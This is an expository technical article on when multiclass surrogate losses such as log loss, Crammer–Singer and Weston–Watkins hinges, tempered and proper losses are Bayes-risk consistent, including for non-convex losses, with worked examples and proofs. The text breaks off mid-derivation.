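# Bayes-risk consistency of multiclass surrogate losses, and whether it holds for non-convex losses

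## What a surrogate loss is asked to guarantee

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of k classes, such as a photograph to one of 1,000 kinds of object. Its error rate is the probability that it picks the wrong class on a new example, and this is usually what matters. Because the error rate is very hard to minimise, engineers rarely train on it directly. They minimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss, and expect the error rate to fall with it. Bayes-risk consistency is the guarantee that when the average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate approaches the lowest value any classifier can reach.

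For two classes, a convex loss needs to meet only one mild condition to guarantee Bayes-risk consistency. But Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, found that many seemingly natural extensions of two-class methods to more than two classes lose this guarantee.

### Classes, posteriors and activations

Each example is a pair of an input x and a label y, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. The input does not always determine the label, since two patients with identical scans can have different diseases. The posterior η = (η_1, …, η_k) is the vector of true class probabilities given x, where k is the number of classes. It lies in the probability simplex, the set of all vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one. A posterior on the boundary of the simplex has at least one zero entry, which means that some class is impossible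 for that input.

The Bayes classifier uses η to pick a most probable class at every input, and no classifier has a lower error rate. That error rate is the Bayes risk. At a single input, the Bayes classifier errs with probability 1 − max η_i, which is 0.5 when η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

A trained model does not have access to η. It outputs k real numbers, one per class, called activations (or logits, or scores), and its prediction is the class with the largest activation. To turn activations a into predicted probabilities p, most networks use the softmax function:

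p_i = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_k))

Softmax preserves order, so the largest activation always gets the largest probability. Adding the same constant to every activation leaves p unchanged.

The most direct way to reduce the error rate is to minimise the average 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. But a tiny change in a model's weights almost never flips a prediction, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent stays stuck where it started, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) puts it. At the few points where a prediction does flip, the loss jumps and has no gradient. Minimising the number of errors on a training set is also NP-hard, even for linear rules, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so no efficient method of any kind is known that works in general.

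Training therefore uses a surrogate loss L_y(a), which depends on the true class y and varies continuously with the activations a. The standard choice is the log loss, −ln p_y, where p is the softmax of the activations. It is also called cross-entropy or logistic loss.

### An implication between two limits

Write f for the function that takes inputs to activations. Its surrogate risk S(f) is the expected surrogate loss over the whole data distribution, and R(f) is its error rate. The excess risk is either quantity minus its lowest possible value. That lowest value is an infimum, written inf: a floor that functions can approach as closely as one likes, even if none of them attains it. A loss is Bayes-risk consistent if, for every data distribution and every sequence of functions f_1, f_2, …,

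S(f_n) → inf S implies R(f_n) → inf R,

where inf R is the Bayes risk. Researchers use several names for this or close relatives of it, among them Bayes consistency, Fisher consistency and the "consistency transfer property", the last from Wang and Scott (2023), in *On Classification-Calibration of Gamma-Phi Losses*. They stress that the sequence is arbitrary. It may come from fitting ever larger datasets, but the implication does not depend on how anyone found the functions. It also gives no assurance that the left-hand side ever happens.

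A statement about all distributions and all functions looks unmanageable, and what makes it tractable is that the problem comes apart. Fix one input and take the expected loss there, with the label drawn from the posterior. This is the conditional risk:

C(a) = η_1 L_1(a) + … + η_k L_k(a)

The surrogate risk is the average of the conditional risk over inputs. If f may be any measurable function, its activations at one input don't constrain its activations at another. One can therefore minimise the conditional risk at each input separately, and the lowest surrogate risk is the average of the lowest conditional risks. A loss is called classification calibrated if, for every η, the largest of the k activations is on a most probable class whenever C is close enough to its infimum. Tewari and Bartlett proved that this condition is equivalent to consistency. The proof takes some work because a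 small average excess risk can include large excesses at a few inputs.

It is a strong assumption that f can be chosen independently at each point. In a linear model, raising an activation at one input also changes it at others, so the problems at different inputs can't be solved separately. Duchi, Khosravi and Ruan (2016), in *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk*, call this a substantial challenge to the whole line of work, whose results offer little for restricted families of classifiers.

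### The log loss at one input

Take the log loss at an input with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Substituting softmax into −ln p_y gives

C(a) = −0.5 a_1 − 0.3 a_2 − 0.2 a_3 + ln(exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + exp(a_3)).

The derivative with respect to a_i is p_i − η_i, so all three derivatives are zero exactly when p = η. Because C is convex, it is minimized there. Solving for the activations gives a_i = ln η_i + c for any constant c. With c = 0 they are (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61), and with c = 2 they are (1.31, 0.80, 0.39). In both cases softmax returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the largest activation is on class 1, the most probable class.

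The minimum of C is about 1.030. For a model to predict class 2, its activation a_2 must be at least as large as a_1. The lowest conditional risk under that constraint is about 1.055, which occurs at a tie, with p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Predicting class 3 gives a still higher conditional risk. So any model that comes within 0.025 of the minimum at this input has to choose class 1. Classification calibration requires a positive gap of this kind for every posterior and every class that is not a most probable one, though the size of the gap may vary.

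The example also shows why a popular justification for surrogates is too weak. *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024) describes the surrogate as a differentiable upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so that reducing the bound reduces the errors. The log loss with base-2 logarithms is such a bound, because when the model errs, the true class has probability at most one half and the loss is at least 1. But at our input the bound can't go below about 1.49, which is useless because an error probability never exceeds 1. An upper bound helps when the surrogate can get close to zero, but it can't when labels are uncertain, so we need to know where the minimum lies.

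If the posterior contains a zero, no finite activations minimise C. For η = (0.7, 0.3, 0), the formula gives a_3 = ln 0, which is minus infinity. With a_1 and a_2 set by the formula, lowering a_3 brings C arbitrarily close to its infimum but never reaches it. The definition of consistency therefore uses limits rather than minimisers.

### The right class, the right probabilities, and a successful training run

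Consistency guarantees only that minimizing the surrogate loss leads to the right class. It does not guarantee that the minimizer gives the right probabilities or that training gets near the minimum, though people often treat these three guarantees as one.

In the example, minimizing the log loss recovered the class probabilities as well as the right class, but a loss can identify the right class without recovering the probabilities. One such loss is −p_y, the negative of the probability that the model gives to the true class. (Up to scale and a constant, this is the mean absolute error between p and the observed label.) Its conditional risk at the same input is −(0.5 p_1 + 0.3 p_2 + 0.2 p_3), which is lowest when all the probability is on class 1. Activations that approach this minimum pick the right class, but the predicted probabilities approach (1, 0, 0), even though the true probability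 of class 1 is only 0.5. Losses on p whose expected value is lowest only at p = η are called strictly proper, and −p_y is not one of them. *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods* (Zhang, 2004) already treated consistency and probability estimation separately, giving conditions for consistency and then showing that some of the consistent formulations can also estimate the class probabilities.

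Neither property guarantees that training will succeed. The slope of the same loss in the true class's activation has size p_y(1 − p_y), so on an example where p_y = 0.001 it is about 0.001, while the log loss has a slope of size 0.999. Training therefore barely corrects a model that starts out badly wrong on an example. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) counts mean absolute error among the losses that tolerate wrong labels in theory but are hard to optimise in practice. Finite data are a separate obstacle. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, points out that consistency is asymptotic and so guarantees nothing about an approximate minimiser learned from a finite sample, and calls it "not relevant" when the model cannot represent every function. That is too harsh for a very flexible network, but Zhong is right to distinguish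 models that can represent every function from those that cannot.

Classification calibration, which is a property of a loss, is different from confidence calibration, which is whether a trained model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In the standard example, given in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), about 80% of the cases to which a calibrated two-class model assigns a positive-class probability of 0.8 belong to the positive class. The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017).

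Neither kind of calibration implies the other. Suppose three classes are equally common overall. A model that outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every input has perfectly calibrated confidence but is wrong two-thirds of the time, however informative the inputs are. A model that outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) wherever the posterior is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) agrees with the Bayes classifier there but is badly overconfident. So the report by Berta and colleagues that modern classifiers are often poorly calibrated is not evidence that those classifiers were trained with an inconsistent loss.

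### Why anyone would give up convexity

A loss is convex in the activations if, between any two activation vectors, it never rises above the straight line joining their losses. The log loss is convex because it is the sum of a linear term and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, both of which are convex. Convexity ensures that every local minimum is global, and it has also made consistency easier to prove.

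The first advantage is smaller in a deep network. Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, observe that the log loss is convex in the activations, and therefore in the weights of the last layer, but not in the weights of earlier layers. They therefore call it "somewhat arbitrary" to insist on a convex loss at the output.

Convexity also has a drawback. A convex loss defined over all activations has no upper bound unless it is constant, and a constant loss is useless. Suppose the true class is fixed, the activations move along a straight line, and one step towards the right answer lowers the loss by d > 0. The slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right, so each equal step in the opposite direction raises the loss by at least d. After n such steps the loss has risen by at least nd, which grows without limit.

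For the log loss with three classes, activations (−s, 0, 0) and true class 1, the loss is 1.10 at s = 0, 10.69 at s = 10 and 100.69 at s = 100. The example at s = 100 adds as much to the total loss as about a thousand correctly classified examples with activations (3, 0, 0). That may be appropriate if its label is correct, but if the label is wrong, training will distort the model to fit a mistake. *Making Convex Loss Functions Robust to Outliers using e-Exponentiated Transformation* (2019) describes the same problem in linear classifiers, where such outliers can move the separating boundary a long way.

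A bounded loss limits what any one example can contribute, and by the argument above a useful bounded loss cannot be convex in the activations. Amid and colleagues built one by replacing the logarithm and exponential in the log loss with "tempered" versions, whose shapes depend on two temperatures, t1 and t2. The loss is bounded when t1 is below 1, and it is not convex when t1 is below t2. They trained a small network on a two-dimensional toy problem, giving wrong labels to examples far from the boundary. The log loss produced a badly distorted boundary, and bounding the loss reduced the distortion. More recently, *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that bounded losses withstand wrong labels better than unbounded ones.

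Non-convex losses are now also used in language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares fine-tuning with the log loss and with −p_y, which it describes as recently popular. The motive for using −p_y is that the log loss can overfit on long outputs. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) classifies training objectives as convex or concave functions of p. By that definition −p_y is convex because it is linear, but it is not convex as a function of the activations, since it is bounded and not constant.

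Many of the known conditions for multiclass consistency assume convexity, so they do not apply to these losses. Amid and colleagues stated that their loss is still consistent and gave a short proof. Wang and Scott judged the proof incomplete because it omits posteriors on the boundary of the simplex, where a class has probability zero and the minimising activations can go to infinity, but the claim could still be true. Does the error rate approach the Bayes risk whenever a loss of this kind approaches its minimum, at every posterior including those on the boundary? If only some non-convex losses have this property, how do they differ from the rest?

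## The test at a single input, and how it carries over to the error rate

Classification calibration, the condition at a single input, has several definitions. The choice among them makes no difference for many familiar losses, but it matters when the minimum lies at infinity, which is the case in dispute for the tempered loss.

### Three statements of the condition

Write C_η(a) for the conditional risk of activations a when the posterior is η, and V(η) for its infimum over all a. Wang and Scott use a definition that goes back to Zhang's 2004 paper. A loss is classification calibrated if, for every posterior η and every class y with η_y < max η_i,

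inf { C_η(a) : a_y = max a_i } > V(η).

The left-hand side is the lowest conditional risk for a model that ranks y first or tied for first. The gap is the difference between the two sides, which was 0.025 for class 2 in the log-loss example. Both sides are infima, so the definition makes sense even where no minimiser exists.

Tewari and Bartlett put the same idea geometrically. Each activation vector a produces a loss vector z = (L_1(a), …, L_k(a)), which lists the loss for each possible label. The conditional risk is the inner product of η and z, and minimising it amounts to sliding a plane perpendicular to η until it just touches the set of loss vectors. Because the inner product is linear in z, replacing the set with its convex hull S does not change the minimum, even if the loss is not convex. Tewari and Bartlett call S classification calibrated if some rule can name a class from z alone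 such that, whenever the named class is not a most probable one, the conditional risk exceeds its minimum by at least a positive gap. They show that if the loss treats all classes alike, the rule can name the class with the smallest loss. *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (2023) restates their definition and notes that for such losses the ordinary rule of choosing the class with the largest activation also works.

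The two definitions can disagree, but only for perverse losses. Tewari and Bartlett give a two-class example, a squared hinge with the sign of its argument reversed, which is small when the true class has the *lower* activation. Its set of loss vectors is the same as for the ordinary squared hinge, so S is calibrated, but the largest activation now belongs to the wrong class. Wang and Scott exclude such cases by requiring that a class with a larger activation never has a larger loss.

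If the boundary of S is smooth at a point, only one posterior has its minimum there, and symmetry then ensures that the classes with the smallest loss are most probable. At a corner, several posteriors share a minimising loss vector. If the most probable class differs among them, no rule based on z can pick it correctly for all of them.

Amid and colleagues use a shorter definition, which requires every class with the smallest loss at a*, the minimiser of the conditional risk, to be a most probable class. This version omits the gap and the sequences. The omission matters little when a finite minimiser exists and every point with near-minimal risk lies close to it. When no finite minimiser exists, the condition holds vacuously because there is no a*.

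### From one input to the error rate

For continuous, non-negative losses, classification calibration in the sense of Zhang and of Wang and Scott is equivalent to Bayes-risk consistency. One direction is short. Suppose calibration fails at some η for a class y that is not most probable. Then there are activations a(1), a(2), … that all rank y first while C_η(a(n)) approaches V(η). Choose a data distribution in which every input has posterior η, and let f_n output a(n) everywhere. The surrogate risk approaches its infimum, but the error rate stays at 1 − η_y, which is above the Bayes risk. (If y only ties for first place, raise its activation by a tiny amount. The loss is continuous, so this costs next to nothing.)

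Wang and Scott wrote out this argument because Zhang had proved only that the condition is sufficient. Tewari and Bartlett had already proved both directions for their own definition, using a more demanding construction. They build a sequence of function classes in which, with probability tending to one, the bad function is the one that minimises the average loss on the training data. The failure can therefore occur in normal training.

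For the other direction, suppose that the loss is calibrated. Each posterior then has its own gap, but the gaps might shrink towards zero as the posterior varies, in which case a model could be wrong at many inputs with almost no excess surrogate risk. So we first show that the gap is uniform, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, at every posterior η, C_η(a) ≥ V(η) + δ whenever the activations a rank first a class y with η_y ≤ max_i η_i − ε. Zhang sketched a proof by contradiction in *An Infinity-sample Theory for Multi-category Large Margin Classification*, and Tewari and Bartlett supplied the details for their version.

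Suppose that for some ε, no δ works. Then for each n there are a posterior η(n) and activations a(n) whose conditional risk exceeds V(η(n)) by less than 1/n, but which rank first a class at least ε less probable than the most probable one. Since there are only k classes, the activations rank the same class y first for infinitely many n, and we keep only those n. The simplex is closed and bounded, so a further subsequence of η(n) converges to some posterior η. In the limit, η_y is still at least ε below the largest entry of η.

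The activations a(n) are nearly optimal at η(n), and we need to show that they are also nearly optimal at η. For any fixed a, V(η(n)) is at most the conditional risk of a at η(n), which converges to C_η(a). Hence the limit superior of V(η(n)) is at most V(η), and the conditional risks of the a(n) at η(n) remain bounded. Because losses are non-negative, L_i(a(n)) is also bounded for every class i with η_i > 0, so the change in that class's contribution when η replaces η(n) tends to zero. A class with η_i = 0 contributes nothing at η and a non-negative amount at η(n), so dropping it cannot raise the total. So C_η(a(n)) approaches V(η) while a(n) ranks y first, which contradicts calibration at η.

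The limit η may lie on the boundary of the simplex even if every η(n) is in the interior. A uniform gap therefore depends on calibration at the boundary as well.

The second step averages over inputs. At an input x, the excess error is max η_i − η_y, where y is the predicted class, and this number is between 0 and 1. Inputs where it is less than ε add less than ε to the average. At every other input the surrogate excess is at least δ, so these inputs have total probability at most (S(f) − inf S)/δ. Adding the two parts gives

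R(f) − inf R ≤ ε + (S(f) − inf S)/δ.

If δ were 0.001 for ε = 0.01, a surrogate excess of 0.00001 would guarantee an error rate within 0.02 of the Bayes risk. For any fixed ε, as the surrogate excess goes to zero, the error rate ends up within ε of the Bayes risk. Since ε was arbitrary, the error rate converges to the Bayes risk. Neither step uses convexity. However, the argument does not produce a value for δ, and Wang and Scott expect that concrete bounds will need further assumptions.

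### Why the two-class criterion does not carry over

With two classes, many losses have the form φ(t), where the margin t is the activation of the true class minus that of the other. If φ is convex, the loss is consistent when φ is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. Differentiability matters because a kink at t = 0 can make a tie optimal. Take φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t) + max(0, −t), whose slope is −2 just to the left of 0 and −1 just to the right, and let η = (0.6, 0.4). A tie has conditional risk 1. A small lead of t for class 1 raises the risk to 1 + 0.2t, and the same lead for class 2 raises it to 1 + 0.8t. The tie therefore minimizes the risk, and we cannot tell from it which class is more probable.

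The ordinary hinge, max(0, 1 − t), has no kink at 0 and passes the test. Crammer and Singer extended it to k classes by comparing the true class with its strongest rival:

L_y(a) = max(0, 1 − (a_y − max_{j≠y} a_j)).

This loss is convex in the activations and reduces to the ordinary hinge with two classes. If the class probabilities are η = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and all three activations are equal, every margin is 0, so the loss is 1 for every class and the conditional risk is 1.

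Every other choice costs more. Let class c have the largest activation, with a lead of m over the runner-up. If c is the true class, the loss is max(0, 1 − m). If another class j is the true one, its strongest rival is c and the loss is 1 + a_c − a_j, which is at least 1 + m. For m between 0 and 1, the conditional risk is therefore at least

η_c(1 − m) + (1 − η_c)(1 + m) = 1 + (1 − 2η_c)m ≥ 1 + 0.2m,

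because no class has probability above 0.4. For m greater than 1 it is at least 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That leaves m = 0 with some activation below the top two, and there the loss for the lagging class exceeds 1 while no other loss falls below 1. So the minimum is at equal activations and nowhere else, up to adding a constant to all of them.

The same tie is optimal for (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and for (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so changing the tie-breaking rule would not help. The failure also occurs without exact ties. For the second posterior, the activations (0, ε, 0) select class 2 and have conditional risk 1 + 0.4ε, which approaches the minimum as ε shrinks. If every input has this posterior, the excess surrogate risk goes to zero while the error rate stays at 0.7, above the Bayes risk of 0.6.

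Tewari and Bartlett show that the loss stays inconsistent when the hinge is replaced by any convex φ that is differentiable everywhere with φ′(0) < 0. A version of the calculation above explains why. When class c leads by m, the conditional risk is at least η_c φ(m) + (1 − η_c) φ(−m). By convexity this is at least φ((2η_c − 1)m), which is no lower than φ(0) if η_c is below one half. With two classes, the more probable one never has probability below one half. With three or more, there may be no majority class, and then a lead for any class raises the loss on labels whose total probability is more than one half.

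*Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) extended calibration from the 0-1 loss to any loss matrix, which assigns a loss to each pair of prediction and label. In one of its examples, a classifier can abstain for a loss of ½. Predicting class c has expected loss 1 − η_c, so abstaining is best exactly when no class has probability above one half. The Crammer–Singer hinge is minimized at a tie for these same posteriors. Its minimum therefore still separates inputs where some class has a majority from those where none does, even though the hinge loses information about which class is most probable.

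Other extensions behave differently. Tewari and Bartlett examined four ways of building a multiclass loss from a function φ, applying each to the hinge, the squared hinge, and exp(−t).

| Loss when the true class is y | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer–Singer: largest φ(a_y − a_j) over j ≠ y | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Weston–Watkins: sum of φ(a_y − a_j) over j ≠ y | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
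| Lee–Lin–Wahba: sum of φ(−a_j) over j ≠ y, activations summing to zero | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| φ(a_y) alone, activations summing to zero | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

Even the Lee–Lin–Wahba form, which is consistent in all three columns, can be inconsistent for a φ that passes the two-class test. Tewari and Bartlett's counterexample is φ(t) = max(1 − 2t, 2 − t, 0), which is smooth at 0 but has a kink at −1. At η = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) the conditional risk is lowest at activations (1, 1, −2), so classes 1 and 2 tie even though class 1 is more probable.

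### When a class has probability zero

The last row of the table fails for another reason, even when φ is smooth. Suppose φ(t) = exp(−t). Subtracting the mean ā from the activations removes the constraint on them and gives the loss L_y(a) = exp(ā − a_y), which is convex in a.

Suppose first that all three classes have positive probability. The conditional risk then has exactly one minimiser with mean zero. Its activations are given by a_i = ln η_i minus the average of the three logarithms. They are in the same order as the posterior probabilities, and every less probable class has a positive gap.

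Now let η = (0.7, 0.3, 0). The third class no longer contributes to the conditional risk, so its activation can fall without limit, which lets the other two both rise above the mean. At activations (5, 10, −15), the conditional risk is 0.7 exp(−5) + 0.3 exp(−10) ≈ 0.0047. Along (s, 2s, −3s), the risk approaches its infimum, zero, as s grows, while class 2 keeps the highest activation. Even without label noise, if every input belongs to class 1, the same activations drive the surrogate risk to zero and misclassify every example.

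If class 1 is twice as probable as class 2, the gap for ranking class 2 first shrinks toward zero as the third class becomes rarer. The gap is about 0.031 when the third class has probability 0.1, 0.0073 when it has probability 0.001, and 0.0007 when it has probability one in a million. So the gap is positive at every interior posterior, but no single positive δ bounds it from below at all of them.

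Pires and Szepesvári, in *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016), also note that losses of this form can be consistent when every class has positive probability but are inconsistent in general. A loss that is calibrated only on the interior is still consistent for any distribution under which every class has positive probability at every input. If the average surrogate excess goes to zero, then along some subsequence the excess at almost every input goes to zero, and a gap at each of those inputs is enough to ensure that the right class is eventually predicted. But consistency is meant to hold for all distributions, and inputs with only one possible label are not unusual.

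This loss would count as consistent under Amid and colleagues' definition, because its minimiser gives the right class at interior posteriors and there is no minimiser to check on the boundary. The definition is therefore too weak to imply Bayes-risk consistency, though this is not necessarily a flaw in the loss for which they introduced it.

Their proof for the tempered loss similarly omits the case where η has a zero entry. They choose activations whose predicted probabilities equal η and note that the largest activation then belongs to a most probable class. But in the range they use, with t2 above 1, the tempered exponential is positive at every finite activation. Predicted probabilities are therefore never exactly zero, so no such activations exist when η has a zero entry. Wang and Scott found the same omission in Zhang's 2004 paper and in a 2009 paper on a smoothed version of the hinge.

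Proofs deal with infinity in several ways. Tewari and Bartlett require their corner condition to hold both for S and for its projections, which are formed by deleting the coordinates of some classes. For the exponential example, S consists of the positive vectors with z_1 z_2 z_3 ≥ 1, and its boundary is smooth. Deleting the third coordinate leaves the whole positive quadrant, whose corner at (0, 0) is optimal for every posterior on the first two classes. Wang and Scott, who proved calibration for a family of losses that includes non-convex ones, follow a sequence of activations to its limit, set aside the classes whose activations diverge, and apply calculus to the rest. Zhang's earlier paper instead adds plus and minus infinity to the permitted activations, so that a minimiser always exists. That requires the loss to be continuous at infinity, and Zhang notes that softmax is not. The activations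 (s, s) and (s, 2s) both tend to (∞, ∞), but softmax gives (0.5, 0.5) for the first and approaches (0, 1) for the second. For the log loss, Zhang solves this by shifting the activations so that the largest is always 0.

### A lemma that does not use convexity

The argument is simpler for losses defined through predicted probabilities. Even when activations diverge, the probabilities computed from them stay in the simplex, which is closed and bounded, so Zhang's idea of adding the missing limit points works without treating infinity separately.

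Let L_y(a) = ℓ_y(p), where the link turns activations a into predicted probabilities p. Assume three things:

1. Each ℓ_y is continuous on the closed simplex. It is finite in the interior and may be +∞ at some boundary points, provided that it grows without limit as p approaches them.
2. The link preserves order, so that a_i ≥ a_j implies p_i ≥ p_j, and every interior p comes from some activation vector.
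3. For every posterior η, each p that minimises G_η(p) = η_1 ℓ_1(p) + … + η_k ℓ_k(p) over the closed simplex has its largest entries only on most probable classes.

Then the loss is classification calibrated. (In G_η, a class with η_i = 0 contributes zero, even where its loss is infinite.)

The proof fixes η and omits the classes with η_i = 0. G_η is then a finite sum of continuous functions that are bounded below, so it is continuous, again allowing the value +∞, and has a minimum on the closed simplex. Every minimiser is a limit of interior points, and the link maps some activation vector to each interior point. By continuity, the infimum V(η) over activations therefore equals the minimum of G_η over the simplex, even if no finite activations achieve it.

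Now suppose that calibration fails at η for a class y that is not most probable. Then there are activations a(n) that rank y first, with C_η(a(n)) approaching V(η). Let p(n) be their predicted probabilities. Because the link preserves order, the entry for y is a largest entry of every p(n). Some subsequence of p(n) converges to a point p* in the closed simplex. Weak inequalities are preserved in the limit, so the same is true of p*. By continuity G_η(p*) = V(η), so p* is a minimiser with a largest entry on a class that is not most probable. This contradicts Assumption 3, which completes the proof.

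Given assumptions 1 and 2, assumption 3 is also necessary for consistency. If some minimiser p* has a largest entry on a class y that is not most probable, we can move p* slightly into the interior and slightly towards y. The resulting points have their strictly largest entry on y and come from activations that also rank y first. As the move shrinks, their conditional risk approaches V(η), so consistency fails. Under assumptions 1 and 2, consistency therefore depends only on where G_η has its minima on the closed simplex.

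For the log loss with softmax, G_η is lowest only at p = η, whether η is inside the simplex or on its boundary. At η = (0.7, 0.3, 0), no finite activations are optimal, but the predicted probabilities still converge to η, and the first class gets the highest probability. For the loss −p_y, the minimisers of G_η are exactly the vectors that put all their probability on the most probable class, or divide it in any way among classes tied for most probable. With softmax, this loss meets all three assumptions, so it is Bayes-risk consistent even though it is not convex in the activations.

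The two losses that failed above each violate an assumption of the lemma. Written in terms of softmax probabilities, the Crammer–Singer hinge satisfies the first two assumptions but violates the third, because at η = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) its only minimiser is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all three classes tie. The exponential loss becomes (p_1 p_2 p_3)^(1/3) / p_y, which violates the first assumption because it has no limit at the corners of the simplex. It also violates the third. At η = (0.7, 0.3, 0), G_η is zero all along the open edge between the first two corners, including at (0.2, 0.8, 0), where class 2 has the largest entry even though class 1 is the most probable.

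## When minimising the loss reveals the class probabilities

Minimising the log loss reveals the probability of every class, while minimising −p_y reveals only the most probable class. The log loss reveals all the probabilities because it is strictly proper, a property that does not depend on convexity in the activations.

### Proper losses

A loss ℓ_y(p) on predicted probabilities is proper if, for every posterior η, predicting p = η minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if p = η is the only minimiser. Statisticians call proper losses proper scoring rules. A weather forecaster whose pay falls as a strictly proper loss rises earns the most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe.

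Besides the log loss, the standard example is the squared error, or Brier score. It treats the label as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and adds up the squared differences from p:

ℓ_y(p) = (1 − p_y)² + Σ_{j≠y} p_j² = 1 − 2p_y + Σ_j p_j².

Averaging over labels drawn from η and completing the square gives the expected loss

G_η(p) = 1 − Σ_j η_j² + Σ_j (η_j − p_j)².

Only the last sum depends on p, and it is zero exactly when p = η.

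*Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) classifies the 0-1 loss as proper but not strictly proper, because any p that ranks the most probable class under η first has the same expected loss as η. The absolute loss, which is −p_y rescaled and shifted, is not proper, because at η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the prediction (1, 0, 0) has a lower expected loss than p = η.

### The excess risk is a Bregman divergence

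For a proper loss, the excess conditional risk measures how far p is from η, and the loss determines the measure. As before, V(η) is the lowest expected loss at posterior η, and properness means that V(η) = G_η(η).

Now fix a prediction p and let the posterior vary. G_η(p) = Σ η_i ℓ_i(p) is linear in η, so its graph over the simplex is a flat plane. The plane never dips below V, because V is the lowest value that any prediction achieves. It touches V at η = p, because p is an optimal prediction there. So V is the lower envelope of a family of planes, which makes it concave, and the plane belonging to p is tangent to V at p. Where V is differentiable,

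G_η(p) = V(p) + ∇V(p) · (η − p).

Subtracting V(η) gives the excess conditional risk:

G_η(p) − V(η) = V(p) + ∇V(p) · (η − p) − V(η).

This is the height of the tangent plane above V at the point η. It is called the Bregman divergence between η and p generated by the convex function −V, and it is never negative. If V is strictly concave, each tangent plane touches it at only one point, so the divergence is zero only at p = η and the loss is strictly proper. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, credit the underlying theorem for two classes to Savage, and Williamson, Vernet and Reid give the form for any number of classes.

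For the log loss, V(η) = −Σ η_i ln η_i, which is the Shannon entropy. Its gradient has entries −ln p_i − 1, and substituting them leaves

Σ η_i ln(η_i / p_i),

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the squared error, V(η) = 1 − Σ η_i² and the formula returns Σ (η_i − p_i)², in agreement with the direct calculation. At η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the KL divergence is 0.025, which is the gap found earlier for ranking class 2 first. The squared distance is 0.02.

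The construction also runs backwards. Given any differentiable concave function V on the simplex, the formula

ℓ_i(p) = V(p) + ∇V(p) · (e_i − p),

where e_i is the corner for class i, defines a proper loss whose lowest expected value is V. (Strictly, a non-negative loss may also need an added constant.) Choosing a proper loss therefore amounts to choosing a concave function. Researchers do use this freedom: *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) cites recent work that trains language models with proper losses other than the log loss, and work that learns the proper loss itself.

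Williamson and colleagues also prove that the expected value of a proper loss never falls as p moves away from η along a straight line in the simplex. If the loss is strictly proper, a local minimum in p at a single input is therefore the global one, even if G_η is not convex in p.

### Changing the link relabels the activations

A network outputs activations, so a proper loss needs a link to turn them into probabilities. A proper composite loss is a proper loss applied after a link, L_y(a) = ℓ_y(p(a)). (Williamson and colleagues use "link" for the map in the opposite direction, from probabilities to activations, and call this one the inverse link.)

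If two links both reach every point in the interior of the simplex, the conditional risk takes the same values G_η(p) under each. It therefore has the same infimum and approaches it at the same p. The links differ only in which activations produce that p. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) makes the same point by calling a link a re-parameterisation, which does not change the lowest conditional risk.

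Convexity, on the other hand, does depend on the link. For example, the squared error after softmax is not convex. With two classes, let t be the activation of the true class minus that of the other. The loss is 2(1 − p_y)², which is 0.50 at t = 0, 1.93 at t = −4 and 2.00 at t = −8. If it were convex, its value at t = −4 would be at most 1.25, the average of its values at t = 0 and t = −8. The non-convexity also follows from the earlier argument about bounded losses, since this loss never exceeds 2.

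Replacing softmax with p_i = a_i/2 + c, where the constant c makes the entries sum to one, makes the predicted probabilities linear in the activations, apart from a constant. The squared error is a convex quadratic in p, so it is also convex in a as long as the activations give non-negative probabilities. The two versions compare as follows at η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Squared error | With softmax | With p_i = a_i/2 + c |
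|---|---|---|
| Activations at the minimum, up to a common constant | (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61) | (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) |
| Predicted probabilities there | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Lowest conditional risk | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Convex in the activations | no | yes, where every p_i ≥ 0 |

With unlimited data and a model that can represent every function, minimising either loss gives the same probabilities. The softmax version has no false minimum at this input, because its gradient is zero at finite activations only when p = η. However, it becomes very flat when p is close to a wrong corner of the probability simplex, which can slow training.

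### When the matching link gives convexity

The link p_i = a_i/2 + c comes from a general recipe. For a proper loss with lowest expected value V, the matching link pairs p with the activations

a = −∇V(p), up to a constant added to every entry.

For the squared error, this gives a = 2p. For the log loss, it gives a_i = ln p_i plus a constant. Softmax inverts this map, so the usual combination of softmax and log loss is already a matched pair.

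To see why matching produces convexity, substitute a = −∇V(p) into the formula for ℓ_y. The loss becomes V(p) + a · p − a_y. Because V is concave, and its gradient plus a is zero at p, no other q in the simplex makes V(q) + a · q larger. Hence

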